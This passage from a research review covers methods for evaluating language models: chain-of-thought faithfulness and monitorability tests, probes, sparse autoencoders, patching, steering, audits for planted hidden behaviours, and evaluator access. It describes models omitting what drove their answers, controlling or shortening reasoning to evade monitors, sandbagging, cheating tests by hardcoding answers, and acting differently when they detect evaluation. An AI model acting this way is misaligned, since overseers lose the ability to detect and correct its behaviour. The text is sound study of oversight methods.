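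Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text leaves out some of what happens inside a network. When they generated many responses to each question, the chance that at least one of 16 acknowledged the professor's hint was close to 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others. Generating more responses hardly helped with hints in hidden data or visual marks, so their explanation fits some hints much better than others. Even where it fits, a user normally sees only one response, which may not mention the hint.

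### Altering the reasoning

Evaluators can also edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the model reasons that an applicant has £900 a month left after bills and the repayments would be £1,000, so she cannot afford the loan. The evaluator changes £900 to £1,900 and lets the model finish. If the model still refuses the loan, either its answer did not depend on the figure or it detected the error.

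Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed several tests of this kind:

- *Truncation* cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer immediately.
- *Adding mistakes* puts an error into one of the steps.
- *Filler* replaces the reasoning with dots.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords it, which should destroy any message hidden in the exact wording.

The paraphrasing test gave no sign that hidden messages contributed much to accuracy. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), truncating the reasoning showed that models had often settled on an answer early. Models changed their answers much more often after an error in the reasoning if it broke the question into smaller ones, which suggests that they relied on that reasoning more.

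If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut short, it did not need the rest of the text, but this doesn't make the text false. A model that can answer 7 × 8 without written reasoning can still give a correct derivation. Lanham and colleagues found that faithfulness on this measure rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. The fall may only mean that larger models need less written reasoning for the same questions. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) also points out that the finding came from only one family of models.

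Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler test to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. In many settings more than 20% passed, and in one setting 60% did. They also fine-tuned models to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether the answer changed. For one model, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

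The two kinds of test can disagree because a hint can change the model's reasoning, and so its answer, without the model mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that this happens. An applicant who was refused could therefore read the reasoning that led to the refusal and still not learn what prompted that reasoning.

### Predicting behaviour on changed inputs

A model's stated reason should let someone predict what the model will do when the input changes, and counterfactual simulation tests check whether it does. Some researchers instead add words to the input that change the model's answer, then check whether the new explanation reflects those words.

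These tests need only queries and work on explanations written after the answer. But as with the bank that hides its use of age, the evaluator has to think of the right change to the input. A vague reason for refusing an applicant, such as "her overall financial profile", doesn't predict how any change would affect the answer, so the evaluator should count it as a failure rather than leave it out.

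### Detecting a particular behaviour

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can detect a particular property of a model's behaviour from the information available to it. It depends on both the model and the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of faithful reasoning in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't process French. Conversely, a chain of thought that leaves out much of the model's reasoning may still reveal a plan to cheat.

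In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of monitorability, which fall into three groups:

- *Intervention* evaluations extend the hint test. For example, the evaluator adds a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer.
- *Process* evaluations use problems that experts think require one of a few known theorems. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor looks for one of those theorems in the reasoning.
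- *Outcome-property* evaluations use behaviour that the evaluator can verify separately. If a model passes the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

The main score is:

Monitorability = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and random guessing scores 0.25. The score uses separate rates for cheating and honest work, so it does not change merely because one model cheats more often than another.

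Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In two large training runs, *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results, did not make models materially harder to monitor.

Guan and colleagues also checked whether their evaluations could detect a deliberate loss of monitorability. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, and some of its chains of thought shrank to single filler words, such as "Weasel". When they penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop, so a smaller set of tests could easily have missed it.

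All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at interpreting other OpenAI models. OpenAI has released data and code for some of the evaluations, but others rely on private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole set.

### GPT-6 Astra and later findings

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the model was released in September, reported a substantial fall in monitorability from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than Sol and left them empty or nearly empty more often. Most, but not all, of the gap in monitorability closed when Astra wrote more. On medical cases, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Turpin and colleagues found the same failure in 2023. However, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, and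 monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol.

Astra was also better at controlling its reasoning. Evaluators measure this by giving a model instructions about its chain of thought, such as to reason through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a March 2026 study in which most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. On a later test, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A model with this ability could leave incriminating plans out of its reasoning, although the test doesn't show that it would.

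OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. But its ordinary tests, without that instruction, also show a decline. OpenAI released Astra partly because the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions.

The problem seems to extend beyond Astra. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though it still considered the reasoning legible and informative. In December, the UK's AISI concluded from its own testing that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

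A monitor may miss more violations when it can read a model's reasoning. Exame reports an OpenAI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the difference or say how many records it used. Plausible justifications in the reasoning may have persuaded the monitor that some violations were acceptable.

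### Can a model hide reasoning it needs?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) distinguishes between a model's *propensity* to write out its reasoning and the *necessity* of doing so for some tasks. A model may describe a simple lie in its written reasoning out of habit, and it could stop doing so. But if a task takes too many steps for the network to complete internally, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a monitor can read them too.

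Some evidence supports this argument. In one group of tests by Guan and colleagues, the only clear cases of unmonitorable behaviour came from tasks where the model just had to lie about finishing its work, which takes little reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought.

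However, the range of such tasks is growing. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better, and models with certain designs, can reason better without writing. They expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

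Training can also weaken the link between reasoning and behaviour. If developers penalise a model whenever its chain of thought reveals cheating, the model may learn to hide the cheating rather than stop. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists less deliberate causes, such as accidentally letting the grader see the reasoning. Even grading only the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling their reasoning, but the study from March found the opposite.

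Further training may partly reverse the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own outputs. This improved monitorability in three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it creates less incentive to learn to fool one.

The argument from necessity therefore applies only to particular tasks, and the set of tasks changes with each new model. Before relying on a chain of thought to detect sabotage, an evaluator should check whether the model can carry out the same sabotage with its reasoning turned off.

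### Summaries, raw reasoning and internals

Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, or nothing. Guan and colleagues left Gemini 2.5 and 3 and the Claude 4 models out of their tests because the APIs for those models gave only summaries at the time. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the reader can't tell whether the full chain of thought did.

In a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though answers to multiple-choice questions may just be too short to mention the hint. Either way, someone who saw only the final answers would greatly underestimate how often the models had acknowledged the hint.

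| What the evaluator has | What the evaluator can test |
|---|---|
| Final answers | Whether hints change answers, and whether stated reasons predict behaviour on changed inputs |
| Summaries of the reasoning | The same, plus whether the summaries mention a hint |
| Raw reasoning | The full hint test, and monitorability from the chain of thought |
| Raw reasoning and the ability to edit it | Whether truncation, mistakes or filler change the answer |
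| Weights and activations | Whether forgetting a step changes the answer, and which internal information the answer depends on |

A model's raw reasoning counts as grey-box access if the product hides it. Outside evaluators may get it only briefly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo could not see the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on how often each model wrote that it was being tested.

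Davies and Bearman want developers to report whether outsiders can see the raw reasoning, how readable and faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much the reasoning helps those monitors. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one of these. Outsiders cannot check the other figures without the raw reasoning.

An evaluator who reads the raw reasoning and finds no mention of a hint still cannot tell from the text alone whether the hint affected that particular answer. Comparing many answers with and without the hint shows its average effect. The evaluator has to intervene on the model's activations to trace the hint's influence on one answer.

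## Using a model's internals as evidence

An evaluator can trace a hint's influence on a single answer by recording the model's activations, changing some of them and running the model again. This method is part of *mechanistic interpretability*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

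Evaluators mainly use probes and sparse autoencoders to read activations, and activation patching and steering to change them. Reading activations requires at least grey-box access, while changing them usually requires white-box or de facto white-box access.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. The evaluator collects activations from one layer for a set of labelled inputs, such as honest and dishonest answers, then trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The probe can then classify new inputs.

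In the toy loan network, the first activation is income minus debt, and the second is debt minus half the income. When both are above zero, the first plus twice the second equals the debt. For the applicant with activations of 1 and 0.5, this gives a debt of 2, or £20,000. A probe could learn this formula from examples.

An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Suppose the network had a third unit that copied the applicant's age, with an output weight of zero. A probe could read her age perfectly, although age would never affect a decision. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue many kinds of information in language models' activations, such as grammatical categories and sentence length. They warn that researchers still need to be careful about what the presence of information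 proves. To find out whether a model uses a property, an evaluator has to change that property inside the model, as with the pathology models that recorded an image's hospital.

A probe can also learn the wrong property. If the dishonest answers in the training set are longer than the honest ones, the probe may detect length instead of dishonesty, so the evaluator should test it on examples from another source. A large probe may also compute the property itself from other information in the activations. A small probe avoids this but can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

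### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that the evaluator has thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few *features* from a long list, which researchers hope will correspond to recognisable concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

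x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in h)

Here x is the list of activations, h gives the activity of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The weights W and constants b come from training on many activations. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity so that most features stay at zero. One common size has about 65,000 features, of which 20 to 200 are usually active at a time.

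To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a person or a language model what those texts have in common. An evaluator can then see which labelled features are active when the model being evaluated answers a question.

The penalty on activity can produce misleading features. Suppose the activations are (3, 4), where the first number represents "red" and the second "square". Two separate features could reconstruct this exactly with activities of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single "red square" feature pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8) could also do so with an activity of only 5. The combined feature therefore gives a lower loss if red squares are common enough, even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

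*Feature absorption* is a related problem. Everything red is coloured, so fewer features need to be active if one represents "red" and another represents "coloured but not red". Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with S might miss an arbitrary 5% of them. An evaluator who used such a feature as a detector would not know which cases it missed.

The reconstruction also leaves out some information, and the labels may be wrong. Like a probe's result, an active feature does not show that the model used the concept.

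### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests whether part of a model affects its output. The evaluator needs two similar prompts that lead to different outputs, and a score that measures the difference. In the hint test, the *clean* prompt could include the hint that a professor favours answer C, and the *corrupted* prompt could mention the professor but no opinion. The score could be the model's preference for C over the answer it gives without a hint.

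1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.
4. Repeat step 3 for other components.

The result for each component is:

Normalized effect = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is 0 and the patched score is 3, the effect is (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75. Restoring this one component recovers three-quarters of the hint's effect on the model's preference. An effect of zero means restoring the component alone leaves the score at its corrupted value.

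The effects of different components need not add up to 1. Suppose two components both carry the hint, and either is enough to produce the full score. Restoring either one in the corrupted run has an effect of 1. But removing one of them from the clean run does not change the score, because the other still carries the hint. An evaluator who tried only removal could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

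The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the test measures. If the evaluator replaced the professor with a taxi driver who favours C, patching would show where the model represents the professor's authority but could miss the parts that carry the suggested answer.

### Steering

*Steering* changes how strongly a model represents a concept and measures the effect on its behaviour. The evaluator starts with two contrasting sets of prompts, such as ones written by men and by women, and subtracts the average activations for one set from the average for the other. This gives a direction v. The evaluator then adds a multiple of v to the activations h in one layer while the model runs:

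h′ = h + λv

A larger λ gives a stronger push, and a negative λ pushes the other way. The result is the model's behaviour at each value of λ. Too strong a push can make the model incoherent, and some concepts may not correspond to a single direction.

Steering can also change more than the evaluator intended. Suppose an evaluator tries to raise the debt in the toy network by adding to the activations in the debt probe's proportions of 1 to 2. Adding 0.5 to the first activation and 1 to the second brings both to 1.5. The probe's reading rises from £20,000 to £45,000, but the network's score stays at 1.5. An applicant who earned £60,000 and owed £45,000 would produce the same activations, so the change also doubled the income they represent, and the two effects on the score cancelled out. An evaluator who missed this might conclude that the network ignores debt.

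### Scoring sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders indirectly. SAEBench does this with eight metrics, which Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. One metric tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a known concept, such as a text's language. Another tests whether the features separate related facts, so that an evaluator can change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan while its answer about which language Parisians speak stays French.

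Researchers had usually judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues found that improving this measure did not reliably improve the others. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics. They also acknowledge that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the tasks.

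Some of these metrics are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations from the suite and concluded that nobody should use two of them. Both switch off the features most associated with a concept. *Spurious correlation removal* checks whether this stops a probe from, for example, using gender to guess someone's profession. *Targeted probe perturbation* checks whether it damages the probe for that concept without damaging probes for other concepts.

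With 500 features switched off, both metrics gave lower scores to autoencoders that had trained longer. Chanin also scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. At one setting, the average targeted probe perturbation score was 0.094, but two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. On artificial data where the true features were known, spurious correlation removal could give better autoencoders worse scores.

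This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka, which did well on both metrics, though it also did well on others that Chanin found more reliable or did not test. The best metric in the audit tests concept recognition on 113 datasets instead of the original five, but even it was poor at separating similar autoencoders. When Chanin compared four variants of Matryoshka, he could confidently distinguish them on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction.

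It is also unclear how much sparse autoencoders learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared them with baselines in which part of the autoencoder kept random weights. Classifiers using the five most relevant features scored only 3–8% lower with these baselines than with fully trained autoencoders. A feature that detects a concept is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the model's own concepts.

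### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests tools by whether they can predict the effects of changes inside a model. Half of the benchmark is about finding *circuits*, the components and connections responsible for a task. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

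To score a circuit, they replace everything outside it with activations from a different prompt and calculate how much of the model's original preference remains, as a fraction like the normalized effect. A fraction of 1 means the circuit alone accounts for the preference. They repeat this for ten circuit sizes and combine the distances from 1 into a single score, so 0 is best. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, random circuits scored 0.74 on both the apple task and difficult science questions. The best methods scored 0.01 on the apple task, while the best method on the science questions scored 0.18.

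The best methods used gradients to approximate patching, which is much faster than patching every connection. Exact patching was sometimes worse. On the benchmark's model built to contain a known circuit, the best gradient method scored 0.81 at ranking true connections above false ones and exact patching scored 0.28, where guessing would score 0.5. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when several change together.

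The other half of the benchmark is about finding where a model stores a particular concept. For example, 17 + 25 involves carrying a one, while 30 + 47 does not. If the evaluator has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying the stored value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 gave the predicted answer, averaged over its layers.

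| What the evaluator copies | Chosen answer in science questions | Position of that answer in the list | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to represent the concept | 88% | 74% | 54% |
| A selection of the original activations | 85% | 69% | 47% |
| A selection of sparse autoencoder features | 74% | 55% | 38% |

Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the original activations, and in these three cases they were worse. Every method scored low on addition, perhaps because the model doesn't add by carrying. A low score can therefore mean either that the tool failed or that the evaluator's theory of the model is wrong.

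*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark. Entrants found better circuits by combining several methods, and were much better at finding concepts when they used non-linear methods. Non-linear methods are more flexible, so it would be sensible to check that they aren't computing the concept themselves, as a large probe might.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

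These benchmarks don't show whether the tools help an auditor find a problem that nobody has described in advance. To study this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), four teams with different access searched for a planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in how developers reward a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill, and the same teams can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

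Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They created 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. Each had one of 14 behaviours it would not readily admit, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its behaviour. A search succeeded if any guess was right. The agent searched each model 16 times with each tool.

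| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind of tool | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text without the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Evaluator chooses the first words of the reply | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

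The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on those most resistant to questioning. In the hardest group, no tool, white-box or black-box, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

In one case, the agent had to discover that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, it succeeded in one of 16 searches. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because it saw active features related to regulation and asked about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this, but when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users.

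An agent can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

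AuditBench compares tools rather than levels of access, since an evaluator with the weights can also use the black-box tools. Some black-box tools require removing the chat format or writing the start of the model's reply, which a customer can't do in a chat window. An outside evaluator would need the developer to allow this.

The results may not apply to other auditors or models either. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use tools better with less help. The main results come from versions of a single model with planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

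### A bias audit with prompts and steering

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compares white-box and black-box tests for bias. In one of its four tasks, language models classified 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks based on their profiles.

In the black-box test, the researchers stated in the prompt that the applicant was female or male and compared the average probability of a "bad" rating between the two. In the white-box test, they left gender out of the prompt and steered the model between masculine and feminine. They first removed any gender signal already present along the steering direction so that every profile had the same starting point. They then varied the steering coefficient λ from −1 to 1 and measured the slope of the probability against λ.

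They later added a second black-box test, which left gender unstated but gave the applicant a first name. The table shows the results in percentage points. A negative number means the model was less likely to rate women as bad risks.

| Model | Steering, first dataset | Steering, second dataset | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −4.82 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
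| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −0.93 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.78 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| A finance version of Llama 3 8B | −3.66 | −2.15 | 1.10 | −1.84 |

An auditor who only changed the stated gender would have found little bias in Llama 3.1. Steering suggested much more, and the test with names gave a similar result to steering. For the finance model, changing the stated gender showed bias in the opposite direction from the other tests. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering detects real bias that the simpler test misses.

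The results with names are the best evidence for this conclusion, but they also show that a better black-box test could have found most of the bias in Llama 3.1. The auditor would have needed to think of using names, and the steering result gives a reason to look for such a test. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where names produced a smaller gap than stating the gender did. Names can also suggest age or social class, which may explain some of their effect.

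The results of a task about criminal trials were harder to interpret. The models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a short statement written in either African American or mainstream English. Saul-7B, a legal model, had a conviction rate 2.9 percentage points higher for statements in African American English. Steering it towards "black" raised the rate by 19.7 points, but by only 4.6 points when the steering direction came from another dataset and was applied at a different layer. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted black defendants 14.7 points less often.

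These tests may all be accurate but measure different things. A model might be lenient when a prompt mentions race and still associate a way of speaking with guilt. An AI system used in court would receive information about real defendants through its prompts, so the steering result alone does not show how it would treat them. To learn this, an auditor would have to test the system on the kind of text it receives in use.

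Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether gender steering changed anything else in the loan task. They measured how much of the variation in the models' predictions came from each other fact in a profile, such as credit history. For the most important facts, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating the gender and 0.07 for adding names. This is good evidence that steering did not disturb the models' use of those facts the way steering debt disturbed income in the toy network. The check could not detect changes in concepts that the profiles don't record, such as how trustworthy an applicant seems.

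### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse with real users, and evaluators could not tell this from its test outputs.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's model o3. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, when they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ a lot, so only the change within each comparison is informative, but both changes suggest that o3 took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being tested.

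The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow. And removing the reasoning works only if the model writes down its suspicion.

Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview that it was being tested, using probes built from contrasting prompts and a tool that translates activations into words. According to Apollo Research, these methods found unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. So the model represented the idea of a test more often than it mentioned it, but, as with other probe results, this doesn't show that the idea affected its behaviour.

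Steering can test whether a model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The evaluator runs the same tests twice, once normally and once while suppressing the activations associated with being tested, and compares how often the model misbehaves. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

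Steering may have altered more than the models' awareness of the test. The prompts used to find the direction might differ in other ways; for example, the test prompts might contain more ethical dilemmas. Suppressing the direction could then make a model less attentive to ethics, so it would misbehave more even if it had never recognised the test. The honesty steering in AuditBench shows that steering can change a model's answers without revealing its real behaviour.

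An evaluator can run several checks if a model misbehaves more when its activations are steered to suppress its awareness of being tested. Pushing the activations equally hard in random directions would show whether any disturbance causes the same misbehaviour. Ordinary ability tests would show whether steering has damaged the model. The evaluator could also make the test scenarios more realistic and see whether misbehaviour rises in the same way without steering. If misbehaviour does not rise under steering, the result is only weakly reassuring, because the steering may have failed to remove the model's awareness.

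Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should be able to run such tests themselves. It wants them to have access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer uses steering to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should have an equivalent tool. Without one, they can't check a safety claim that depends on those tests.

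Apollo Research evaluates models and would benefit from this access, but the experiment with o3 supports its case. Apollo goes further than this evidence when it says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The experiments it cites show an effect in a few models and settings, but not how large the effect would be in other tests. A black-box test that finds misbehaviour is still informative, since a model that recognises a test would be more likely to hide misbehaviour than to invent it.

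## How much access evaluators get, and on what terms

The developer of a closed model decides which tests outsiders can run on it. An evaluator who wants to read the model's raw reasoning or steer its activations has to ask the developer, who can set conditions on time, contact with staff and publication.

### Queries as a minimum

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone cannot support a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. Both can be right, because black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough for a rigorous one.

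Cen and Alur's main reason is that queries produce evidence about the system itself. Suppose a bank's records show that its loan officers used to refuse women more often than men, and that it trained its classifier on their decisions. The classifier may have learned the same pattern, or the bank may have corrected for it, and the records don't show which. If an auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in sex and gets different decisions, the classifier is the cause. Queries also don't reveal code or data, are easy to repeat, and still work after the bank replaces its model.

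This argument is stronger against relying on documents than against white-box tests, because a model's activations are also evidence about that model. But steering and fine-tuning change the model, so an auditor still needs to query the unaltered product to find out what it does.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed best practice, and may not provide what someone needs to challenge a decision in court. In such cases they would add output probabilities or other information, though they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. Their remaining disagreement with Casper and colleagues is about how often an audit needs more than queries.

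To decide how much more, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The law presumes either that the system complies or that it doesn't, and whoever disputes the presumption has to provide the evidence. In the earlier test, the loan decision changed for 15 of 1,000 applicants, a sample too small to settle whether the true rate was within the 2% limit. With that result, the bank passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if it presumes noncompliance. A developer therefore benefits from restricting access under a presumption of compliance, but has a reason to offer more under the opposite presumption.

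### Theft and trade secrets

Developers fear that an evaluator, or someone who hacks one, could copy a model's weights or learn how to build a similar model. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that some developers worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, according to research cited in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

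Giving researchers access to a model has led to a leak before. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, includes this case. However, Meta had let the researchers download the weights, which most evaluations don't require.

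The RUSI report rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. The table shows some of these ratings, with a dash where the report gives none.

| What the evaluator gets | Copying the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leaks |
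|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Ability to read internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Ability to change internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Query access gets a medium rating for copying risk because a rival can train its own model on the answers, as OpenAI has said the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done. But any customer can send queries, so an evaluator who does the same adds little risk. Giving the evaluator something customers don't have, such as a version of the model without safeguards, is what adds risk.

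The matrix also shows that a developer can grant some kinds of access and withhold others. An evaluator who wants to steer a model, for example, doesn't need its training data, and sharing that data carries different risks.

Hurel and colleagues based their ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They describe the ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project. The ratings can help a developer decide where to put safeguards, but they don't show how likely a leak is.

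### Access levels and assurance levels

Developers and evaluators have lacked a common way to describe the access an evaluator received. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which cover information and time as well as the model. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, raw chains of thought, earlier versions from training, and versions without safety training or filters | Output probabilities, filter responses, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with any objective, and direct access to the filters |
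| Information | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, details of safeguards, and statements about internal tests | Detailed testing methods, tool configurations and settings | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They think leading developers could already offer AL2 without much security risk.

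Deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure". An evaluator who sees only replies may need thousands of them to observe this once, but one who sees output probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single query.

The labels AL1 to AL3 are already becoming ambiguous. Hurel and colleagues adopt them but put raw chains of thought and system prompts in AL2, so readers of a report that lists only "AL1" can't tell whether the evaluator could see the model's reasoning.

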